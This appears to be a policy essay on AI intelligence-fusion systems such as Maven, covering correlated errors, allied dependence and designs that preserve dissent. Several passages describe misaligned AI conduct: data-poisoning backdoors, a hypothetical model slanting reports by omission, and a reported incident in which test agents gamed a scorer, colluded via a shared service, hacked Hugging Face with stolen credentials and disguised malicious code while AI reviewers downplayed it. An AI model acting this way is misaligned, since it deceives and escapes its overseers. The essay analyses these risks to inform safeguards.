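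These experiments fall well short of showing that someone could poison an intelligence picture. Gibberish is a simple behavior that any user would notice. Teaching a model to leave out reports about one particular brigade might take many more documents. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language, and found that further training on clean text weakened it. They did not test whether any of the backdoors from early training would survive realistic safety training. Their largest model was also probably much smaller than today's leading ones.

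If a subtler attack did work, it could start with poisoned pages on the public internet. Several developers might collect the same pages for training and sell their models to different agencies, so buying from several vendors would not remove this shared source of error. Developers can filter their training data and search finished models for triggers. An agency can compare the model's output with that of a model trained on different text, or have analysts read some of the original reports.

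### An update that reaches every user

A software update can introduce a fault in every headquarters on the same day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A fault can also be less obvious than a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's standard tests had looked good, although some testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

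The second case is closer to what could go wrong with fusion software, because the model kept working and its answers still looked plausible. Suppose an update makes a model label some fuel trucks as missile launchers. The map looks normal, and a commander who calls another headquarters to confirm a symbol hears the same label, because that headquarters received the update too. No such failure in a military fusion system is publicly known. (A vendor could also withdraw its service altogether, but users would notice that immediately.)

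Running the old and new versions on the same data before release could catch this kind of fault. If the update mislabels one vehicle in 200 that the old version labels correctly, a comparison on 100 vehicles would miss it about 61 percent of the time, and a comparison on 1,000 would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Someone would still have to examine the vehicles on which the versions disagree, since a good update also changes some labels. Releasing the update to a few headquarters first would limit the damage from anything the comparison missed, but those headquarters would temporarily see a different picture from everyone else.

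### A model that slants its reports

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If such a model summarized intelligence, it could weaken a report's claim by changing "probably" to "possibly", or leave the report out. Ordinary summarizing models already change the certainty of many statements by accident, so a reader could easily mistake a deliberate change for another error. An omission is even harder to notice unless the reader knows the report exists.

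A second copy of the model would be a poor reviewer because it learned in training whatever led the first copy to omit a report. Tests on ordinary questions might not reveal this shared flaw. Suppose two models slant the same 10 reports out of 10,000 and otherwise make independent mistakes on 5 percent of them. Their errors would correlate at only about 0.02, so by the formula for the effective number of judges they would count as nearly two independent judges, even though neither would expose the other's slant on those 10 reports.

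Models could also cooperate, and a July 2026 incident outside intelligence work shows that AI agents sometimes do so against their developer's intentions. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says its agents are supposed to stay isolated from one another in most tests, but it had given them access to a shared internal service for installing software, and agents used it to exchange messages.

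Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the AI evaluation group METR, with help from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

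The incident is strong evidence that developers cannot assume agents are separate just because they were meant to be. It is much weaker evidence that models would conspire to slant intelligence, because the agents were trying to pass a test and, as one researcher pointed out, their training had encouraged collaboration in some settings. The investigators mostly examined one week and did not look into earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

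The investigation illustrates the problem of using a model to check its copies. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyze it, although that model had taken part in the attack. These reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated how concerning the behavior was. Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that either reviewer had lied, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

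People could check a summarizing model by comparing its output with carefully chosen original reports. If a model omits 10 reports out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. If all 10 are among 200 reports about one country, a random sample of 100 from that group will almost certainly include at least one. Analysts could concentrate on the subjects where an omission would do the most harm, and choose those subjects without consulting the model.

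### Correcting the picture everywhere at once

Defenders of a single picture can reply that it is also easier to correct. Suppose fifty headquarters keep separate databases with the same wrong address, and each has a 2 percent chance per hour of noticing the mistake. Each will take 50 hours on average to find and fix it. If they share one database and notice mistakes independently, one of them will notice after about an hour and a half on average and can correct the address for everyone.

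This is a real advantage, and some of the reforms after Belgrade aimed at something similar. The CIA testimony describes new procedures for urgent database updates and a requirement that agencies report when a foreign embassy moves. But the calculation assumes that each headquarters can learn the right address another way. If all fifty rely only on the shared picture, they may never notice the mistake.

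The correction also has to arrive before anyone does something irreversible. In Belgrade, the officer's final warning came after the bomber had taken off. Even a prompt fix may not reach everyone. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but many crashed computers could not download the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand.

The system can fully correct for a fabricated intelligence report only if it has recorded every conclusion that relied on it. It can then withdraw the report and recalculate those conclusions. Without that record, the false claim may remain in summaries, target lists and allies' files. A mistaken correction would spread just as quickly, so someone with separate evidence should check each correction first, even if that causes delay.

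## Allies who rely on one vendor's picture

American allies increasingly use the same fusion software as the Pentagon, so a single fault can now affect several countries. NATO completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations, was due to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement (Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025)).

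### What NATO bought

Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the system reached full operating capability on 22 June 2026 and that SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, announced it on 30 June. SHAPE's own wording, in Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), is narrower and means that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. It does not measure how often the system's picture is right. NATO's security board separately cleared the system for the alliance's classified network.

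A NATO admiral told Janes that SHAPE and the joint command at Brunssum, in the Netherlands, had Maven by March 2026, and that the joint command at Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May. By the end of November, everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it and all 32 member countries had access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026). Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Maven task force, says it has more than 10,000 users.

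NATO owns few sensors, so most of its intelligence comes from its members. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes how Maven combines data from NATO's existing systems for targeting, intelligence and monitoring current operations. No public list shows what each country contributes. A country that supplies intelligence can attach a caveat that limits who may see it or how they may use it, and the software enforces the caveat. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, gives the example of a commercial image marked "not for targeting." A tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting workflow.

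This enforces the supplier's wishes better than trusting people not to forward an email. But suppose the image shows a playground beside a building that the map labels as a barracks. If the tag hides the image from everyone who selects targets, they won't see the only evidence against the label.

### Poland's contract and Europe's alternatives

Poland's contract with Palantir, dated 27 November 2026, is worth about $300 million over five years. Polish forces gained access to the system at signing and will develop full capability over the life of the contract, according to Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* (2026). They will call the system Saturn, and every command and branch will receive it. It is meant to help build a common operational picture and suggest courses of action to commanders, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*.

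Defense Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable capabilities. The ministry is developing two systems of its own, AIRON and NEFRYT, which could eventually replace Palantir's, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026).

France and Germany worried about depending on Palantir, an American company with historical links to the CIA, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported its Maven system, according to bb.lv's *ИИ вместо тысяч аналитиков* (2026), which relays The Times. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). France had just tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise. UNN's *Poland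 has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026) reports that France said in June its domestic intelligence service would leave Palantir for a French supplier.

Most other alternatives are at an earlier stage. France and Germany agreed in July to explore developing their own defense software. The Dutch army uses Palantir's products but wants a European alternative by 2028. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* lists commercial rivals, including Clarity, from the German company Helsing, and HexaForce, from the French company Thales. Thales is discussing HexaForce with several NATO members. None of these alternatives is publicly known to have replaced Maven in a NATO headquarters.

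A European product would end a country's dependence on Palantir, but it might not provide a second judgment. If Arcadia ran the same AI model on the same American reports, it would probably repeat many of Maven's mistakes. A country could also buy Maven and still keep a strong assessment office that often disagrees with Maven's output. It helps to separate four things an ally may depend on.

| What an ally depends on | What could go wrong | What would reduce the risk |
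|---|---|---|
| Palantir's software | Support ends, or an update introduces a fault | Control of updates; a tested replacement |
| The AI model inside it | A government bans the model, or a new one makes different mistakes | Several models, compared on the same data |
| American intelligence | Washington stops sharing it | National satellites, intercepts and agents; other allies |
| The conclusions on the screen | Everyone accepts the same wrong label | Analysts who read the original reports and can record their own view |

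NATO and Poland have mostly addressed the first row. David says NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Poland says Palantir will have no encryption keys and no remote access. These are substantial protections against spying and a sudden shutdown from abroad. The full contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether either customer could repair or rewrite Palantir's code if the company stopped supporting it.

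### The model inside Maven

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to replace a model. Anthropic's Claude was part of the American version of Maven. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses," but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. On February 27, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, he gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

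The department missed that deadline. In October a spokesperson confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, relaying the BBC, cites people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon was still using Claude a week before the announcement. They said data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets, and that the technology also helped prepare one-page reports for senior officials. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that such tools can be hard to remove once they are integrated.

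Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave a more reassuring account. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports him saying that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had replaced Claude without disrupting operations. Both accounts could be true if the old and new models ran side by side for months. But Sankar was speaking for the vendor, and nobody has published a comparison of Maven's output before and after the change.

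Such a comparison would matter because a replacement model can be as accurate as the old one and still make different mistakes. Judging by the grading tests of strong 2026 models, about four in ten of the new model's mistakes might be on questions that the old model got right. Analysts who had learned the old model's weaknesses would have to learn the new one's. Some American allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven, and nothing public suggests that they had a say in the change.

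The legal dispute is unresolved because two courts examined different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under a law about sabotage by an "adversary." Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law that covers risks from "any person." The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's order still blocks the designation made under the first law.

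Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision was public by early December.

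A European skeptic of American AI could also use the appeals court's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a passage saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority thought that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery. If so, an ally's own servers and keys would not protect it from this risk, because any restriction or blind spot is already in the model when it arrives.

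NATO's version of Maven can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, and NATO plans to add more. Having several models makes a ban on any one developer less disruptive, but it reduces errors only if somebody compares the models' answers.

### When the intelligence stops

In March 2025 Ukraine lost some of the data that fed its software, though it kept the software itself. After President Trump quarreled with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States suspended military aid, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed a pause in intelligence sharing. Washington also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government program. It lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to a proposed ceasefire.

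Russia retook most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region around the same time. The pause may have helped, but the Russian offensive had begun earlier, so the pause's effect is hard to isolate. Accounts also differed on how much intelligence the United States withheld and whether warnings of incoming missiles continued.

Owning the servers would not have helped Ukraine, because it lacked new photographs and intercepts. Fusion software can make such a loss harder to notice if it keeps showing the last known positions. Suppose a feed stops on Wednesday and a Russian battalion moves on Thursday. On Friday the map still shows the battalion in its old position, and a commander may think the front is quiet. If the map showed the date of the last observation beside each symbol, he could see that the information was old.

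France could keep helping because it had its own sources. Its defense minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said during the pause that French intelligence was still going to Ukraine. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was now providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He did not explain how he measured this, and a count of reports would be a poor measure of their value. France does have its own spy satellites, though, and most NATO members have nothing comparable.

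### The conclusions on the screen

An ally could run European software on its own servers with its own intelligence and still depend on the software's conclusions, if its officers accept them without reading the underlying evidence. Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's British branch, said that in a war with Russia the common picture and the selection of targets would depend on Maven, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*. He has an interest in saying so, but NATO did buy the system partly for those purposes.

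An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count, and raised the question of how much officers trust such a system. Clubic relays Bloomberg's report that staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. It also reports that Sankar called this inaccurate, said human error was more likely, and deferred to an official report that had not yet appeared. Whichever account is right, an ally that received such a target on a shared map would need its own evidence to discover that the building was a school.

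### Iraq in 2003

France and Germany have doubted two major American warnings and were right about one. In early 2003 both opposed an invasion of Iraq, though neither had established that Iraq's weapons were gone. Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, told the UN Security Council on 5 February that Iraq might have significant stocks of anthrax and botulinum toxin, but he argued that inspections were working and should continue. On 14 February he said that French intelligence had found nothing to establish a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

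Germany's intelligence service was more alarmed about an Iraqi nuclear bomb than some Americans were. Its head, August Hanning, told the *New Yorker* in 2002 that Iraq would have one within three years. The service also supplied the reports from the informant Curveball. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had ruled out joining a war while campaigning for re-election that summer, so German opposition was partly a political choice independent of the intelligence.

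President Jacques Chirac was more skeptical than his foreign minister sounded. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, recalled in his memoir *Disarming Iraq* (2004) that Chirac told him intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other."

The uranium story is a good example. In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, though he said that none had been shipped. The following March, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's review of 2004, American officials learned that the French had based this on the same forged documents. For months, one forgery had looked like agreement between two governments. (Alain Chouet, a former French intelligence official, later told the *Los Angeles Times* that his service had investigated in Niger and warned the CIA that the claim was unfounded. Parts of the French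 government may have disagreed.)

### Ukraine in 2022

In late 2021 the United States and Britain began warning allies that Russia might invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, so the allies mainly disagreed about what President Vladimir Putin meant to do with them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that the Americans had been right. French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January 2022 that he believed Putin had not yet decided to attack. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

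The false claims about Iraq had also made European officials slower to trust American warnings. Their caution was understandable, but a past error about hidden weapons had little bearing on new evidence of Russian plans.

The French were right about how badly an invasion would hurt Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too. Team B had accused American analysts of the same error, known as mirror-imaging. A shared map would have shown every ally the same brigades without settling whether Russia would attack. A label such as "invasion likely" would have been correct but less useful than the disagreement, because France's reasons for doubting an attack were also good reasons to expect that one would go badly.

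### What a doubtful ally adds

An ally that judges separately can be useful even if half of its doubts are wrong, like the sincere dissenter compared earlier with Israel's devil's advocate. Suppose Washington issues ten major warnings, seven true and three false, and the ally doubts two of the true ones and two of the false ones. Half of the warnings it doubts are then false, compared with 30 percent of all ten. Its acceptance of a warning can be informative too, since only one of the six it accepts (17 percent) is false.

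These figures are invented, and two historical cases cannot supply real ones. But the cases do suggest how a leader could act on a doubt before deciding who is right. He can take precautions that would do little harm if the warning were false, and delay steps he could not undo. In 2003 that would have meant more weeks of inspections before an invasion of Iraq. In 2022 it meant preparing evacuations and sending Ukraine defensive weapons before anyone was sure of Putin's decision.

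### The case for a common platform

Separate national systems have a serious drawback in a war because allies have to fight together. Poor connections between units can contribute to accidents like the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. Lubecke says an earlier NATO effort to connect national systems, which grew out of problems in Afghanistan, made slow progress over a decade. His team says it delivers improvements in days or weeks. JATEC's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) expresses NATO's worry that new technology could divide the alliance into "separate national solutions."

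Maven also cuts some decisions from hours to minutes, according to a Times report relayed by bb.lv. If Russian paratroopers moved toward the Baltic states, those hours could determine whether reinforcements arrived in time. A correct warning would be of little use to Estonia if it arrived only after a long coordination process.

The argument for a shared system is strongest for small countries. Poland has one of Europe's largest defense budgets but found no domestic product comparable to Maven. Estonia could not build one alone, and Iceland has no army. Without a shared system, a small ally would probably receive finished summaries from larger ones and have little to check them against. If Maven gives the small ally's analysts the underlying photographs and reports, they may become more independent. That depends on their permissions, because an analyst who can open only the map sees other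 people's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

### Whether national assessments have shrunk

No public evidence shows that any ally has reduced its national assessments because of Maven. The Times reported that about 20 operators can now do work that once took about 2,000 people, but that figure concerns the labor of processing targets and does not count the analysts in European capitals who judge what Russia intends. It closely resembles one that Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University published in 2024, when she compared an American army corps's 20-person targeting cell with a staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

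The loss of independent national judgment is therefore a forecast, but a plausible one. A finance ministry that sees the same picture in every headquarters may ask why it also pays for a separate assessment, much as ODNI called its own centers redundant. European governments are spending money on alternatives, which suggests that they value their independence. But most of that money goes to software, and a country could replace Maven with a domestic product while its assessment office shrank. Small allies are the most exposed because their assessment offices, like INR, may have only one analyst for a subject.

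## Designing AI fusion to preserve rival explanations and dissent

An assessment office that still has its own analysts can disagree with a fused picture only if designers build the software to let it read the original reports and present a different view to the commander. Each of the measures below adds work, reduces secrecy or takes time, and the evidence for them ranges from decades of use in radar to almost nothing.

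### Provenance on every claim

Fusion software could give every original report a permanent number and attach it to each claim that relies on the report. It could also record later steps, such as a translation or a match between two names. The three reports of missile crates in the warehouse would all carry the number of the dockworker's original report, so the software would count his story only once and could find every estimate that relied on it.

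An ally that will not name its informant could supply a code for him, which would show that two reports had the same source without revealing who he was. But if two services were paying the dockworker and each gave him its own code, the software would count him as two sources, so an office that both services trusted would have to compare their lists. When it is still unclear whether reports share a source, the software can use a cautious rule such as covariance intersection, which sometimes wastes good evidence.

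Analysts need to see these links too. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a prototype in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments, lays out the argument for each and checks both against the same documents. The designers tried it on sample scenarios and asked experts for feedback, but this doesn't show whether the prototype makes judgments more accurate.

In December 2024, ODNI set a standard for how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends that analysts also record the prompts they gave an AI system and why they chose the model. That would help a colleague repeat the analysis, although a prompt does not show which documents led the model to its answer.

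### Two aircraft that cross

Software can also postpone choosing between explanations until it has more evidence. Radar engineers do this with multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid described in a 1979 paper.

Suppose a friendly jet flying northeast and a hostile drone flying southeast come so close that the radar detects only one echo. A few seconds later it detects two, one to the north and one to the south. The jet is now the northern echo if both aircraft flew straight, but the southern one if each turned away from the other. Given their speeds and angles, there is a 60 percent chance that they flew straight.

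A simple tracker would choose the straight paths and label the southern aircraft hostile. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both versions and updates their probabilities as new signals arrive. Suppose the southern aircraft now appears to send the right encrypted IFF reply. The jet would do this 90 percent of the time. If the drone were there, a stray signal might produce the same result 1 percent of the time. The two versions now have these weights:

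- straight paths: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006
- turned away: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The chance that the aircraft turned away is 0.36/0.366, or 98 percent. In the meantime, the simple tracker would have shown the friendly jet as hostile.

Each such meeting of two aircraft doubles the number of versions, so ten meetings produce 1,024. Even in a single sweep, a radar can match five close aircraft to five echoes in 120 ways. The software therefore has to delete unlikely versions. Later evidence that favors a version by 500 to 1 would raise its probability from 0.5 percent to 72 percent, but not if the software has already deleted that version. An archive of deleted versions would let an analyst restore one.

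Software could keep "attack," "exercise" and "bluff" open in the same way as explanations of what a missile brigade is doing. But the list may be incomplete, because nobody can list everything a foreign government might be doing the way a tracker can list every way to match two echoes. US agencies' papers on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, for example, left out the true explanation.

AI may help lengthen the list of possible explanations. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation and finance, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models for explanations worth investigating. An AI judge ranked the three best models above reference answers drawn from the experts' own reports. However, the judge scored qualities such as insight and breadth, not whether a list contained the true explanation. Experts also often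 leave ideas they considered out of their final reports, so the reference answers were a poor measure of a human analyst's thinking. Giving the models structured analytic techniques to follow had effects that varied by model.

### The matrix of competing hypotheses

The best known of those techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. US and British government handbooks recommend it as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). For the missile brigade, the matrix might look like this:

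| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers drive to firing positions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Call signs match last year's exercise | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Officers' leave canceled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the launchers are decoys | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, such as the canceled leave, and adds up only the negative ratings. The analyst then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is the bluff.

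It wins partly because a bluff could look like almost anything, so little evidence can contradict it. The rule also leaves out how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis and how common each kind of event is. If the brigade holds an exercise every spring and has never staged a bluff, the matrix doesn't reflect that.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique, known as ACH, on 50 British intelligence analysts, using a problem whose answer could be calculated. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. Half of them had just taken a half-day course in ACH and had to use it, while the others could use any method. The two groups did about equally well, with 36 percent of the ACH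 group and 33 percent of the others choosing the most likely tribe.

Many of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on negative ratings, and 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Only 3 used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 in the untrained group.

The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample.

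Simple arithmetic helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to add up to 100, the average error across all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures across analysts lowered it to 9, and groups as small as three got much of the benefit. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, so this second drop doesn't prove collective insight. But averaging the analysts' figures also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers could not do.

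ACH's one clear benefit was that its users were much better at recognizing which traits were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group, but this did not improve their probability estimates. A fusion system could therefore use the ACH matrix to show which evidence distinguishes between the explanations, and estimate the probabilities some other way. An average would make a good headline figure, as long as the separate estimates appeared beside it.

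The analysts had only 14 months' experience on average, and the problem was much tidier than real intelligence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used evidence of varying reliability and still found that ACH did not make people's probabilities more consistent with one another. The Cipher Brief article argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses at scale. Software could fill in a matrix faster, but the scoring rule would have the same faults.

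### Debates between models

Another proposal is to have AI models debate one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the standard form, in which several models first answer a question separately. In each later round, every model receives all the answers and can revise its own. The majority answer after the last round is chosen. Voting on the first answers without debate takes less computation.

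Copies of one model gain little from debating each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which such debates often failed to beat a vote that used the same amount of computing. One explanation is that some copies switch from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and on average the two cancel out.

In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), five copies of a Qwen model scored 91.2 percent on medical questions by voting and between 90.8 and 91.5 percent by debating. These percentages fit a test of 272 questions, on which the debating and voting scores would differ by at most one question. Three models from different developers scored 93.4 percent by voting, or about six more correct answers. Some of that gain may have come from a stronger model in the group rather than from variety.

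Debates among different models also have a mixed record. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that panels of different small models mostly did not beat the best panel of identical ones. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that a debate among different models beat a simple vote on graduate-level science questions, 54.0 percent to 52.5 percent. Those scores are consistent with a 198-question test, on which the gain would be three more correct answers.

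Debate can also reduce the variety a commander would want. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five different models worked on creative tasks. On one set of tasks, debate scored 85.6 for quality, compared with 79.2 for voting, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 3.41 to 3.29. A version of debate designed to protect variety scored 84.3 for quality and 3.91 for variety, so the loss is avoidable. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) warns that debating models can pressure one another into a wrong consensus, which is a more serious problem. A fusion system that uses debate should therefore store each model's first answer and show it to anyone who asks.

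The choice of models probably matters more than whether they debate, and who developed them is a poor guide to how much their errors differ. An agency could test candidates on old questions whose answers it now knows, and choose accurate models that get different questions wrong. If it has too few such questions, Tieman and Markou's compression test is a rough substitute. Comparing the meanings of the models' answers would not replace that test, because the pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared almost as much error as the most similar pairs. The agency would have to repeat its tests after every update. It would also have to compare complete systems, because two models with the same instructions and search tools may miss the same report.

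### AI skeptics

An AI system could play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role struggle to argue for positions they do not hold. It cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions about risk "under the right conditions." That research involved questions with checkable answers, which intelligence analysts often lack.

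An AI skeptic might also be too easy to steer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it under pressure. A model told to argue for a bluff may produce a persuasive case regardless of the evidence. Analysts would do better to ask it for something they can check, such as the three reports that fit the current judgment worst.

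### A judgment before the AI's answer

An analyst who has already read the AI's answer can no longer judge the question fully independently. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. An analyst who is right 80 percent of the time and judges independently will contradict 80 of those errors, along with 180 correct answers. If she sees the AI's answer first and half the time adopts it without judging the question herself, she will contradict only 40 errors and 90 correct answers. About 31 percent of her objections are right in both cases, so a supervisor who reviewed only her objections would not notice that half of the correct ones were missing.

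The software could hide its answer until the analyst has recorded her own. This adds time to each question, so an agency might do it only for the important ones.

After that, the AI's reasons may help her. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's arguments were less accurate overall than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they seemed to do better than people who had not seen its arguments and usually deferred to it. The finding about the AI's errors came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

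An analyst's separate first judgment adds little if she has read only the AI's summaries. She needs original reports and some evidence that does not pass through the fusion software, such as photographs without the model's labels or a diplomat she can call. In the case of the 1999 Belgrade bombing, for example, the one officer who doubted the target was relying on his own memory of the building. Staffing a desk for this work is expensive because keeping one seat occupied day and night takes about five people.

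Decision-makers may also bypass the analysts. *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, reports a warning by Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI that policymakers frustrated by unexplained conclusions may turn to their own language models for advice. If a policymaker's chatbot runs on the same model that fused the reports, its agreement with the fused picture is weak confirmation.

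### Dissent on the screen and by another route

A map could show the range of estimates beside a symbol, with the dissenter's main reason in a single line. In the brigade example, the map would show "30 to 80 percent; call signs match last year's exercise" instead of "57 percent." The dissenting channel could also send its reason to the duty officer by telephone or a separate message system, so that a fault in the fusion platform could not block it. There is little public evidence on how commanders would use such a display, but the 2002 Iraq estimate suggests that a dissent in a distant text box is easy to miss.

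US rules already support part of this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, grew out of the 2004 reform act (Belfer Center, 2024). It requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, explain their uncertainty, and assess plausible alternatives. Significant differences in judgment between agencies "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers." Maps and charts must meet the same standards as text. In the directive's vocabulary, the signals agency's 30 percent is "unlikely" and the merged 57 percent is "likely," so a map showing only the merged figure would hide a difference that customers should hear about.

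However, the directive applies only to intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's AI office, which now oversees Maven, is not one. So it is unclear whether Maven's shared map has to meet these standards.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires intelligence agencies to list their AI models in a central registry and keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or operations prevent it. Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings. Agencies must give at least 30 days' notice of a planned change to their AI that could seriously affect another agency.

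Neither directive requires a second model or a human judgment recorded before the AI's. Directive 505 also directs the agencies' chief AI officer to "strive to consolidate" AI work with the Defense Department where practical, which could lead more offices to use the same model. But the registry could help expose reliance on one model if auditors can use its entries to count how many agencies rely on each.

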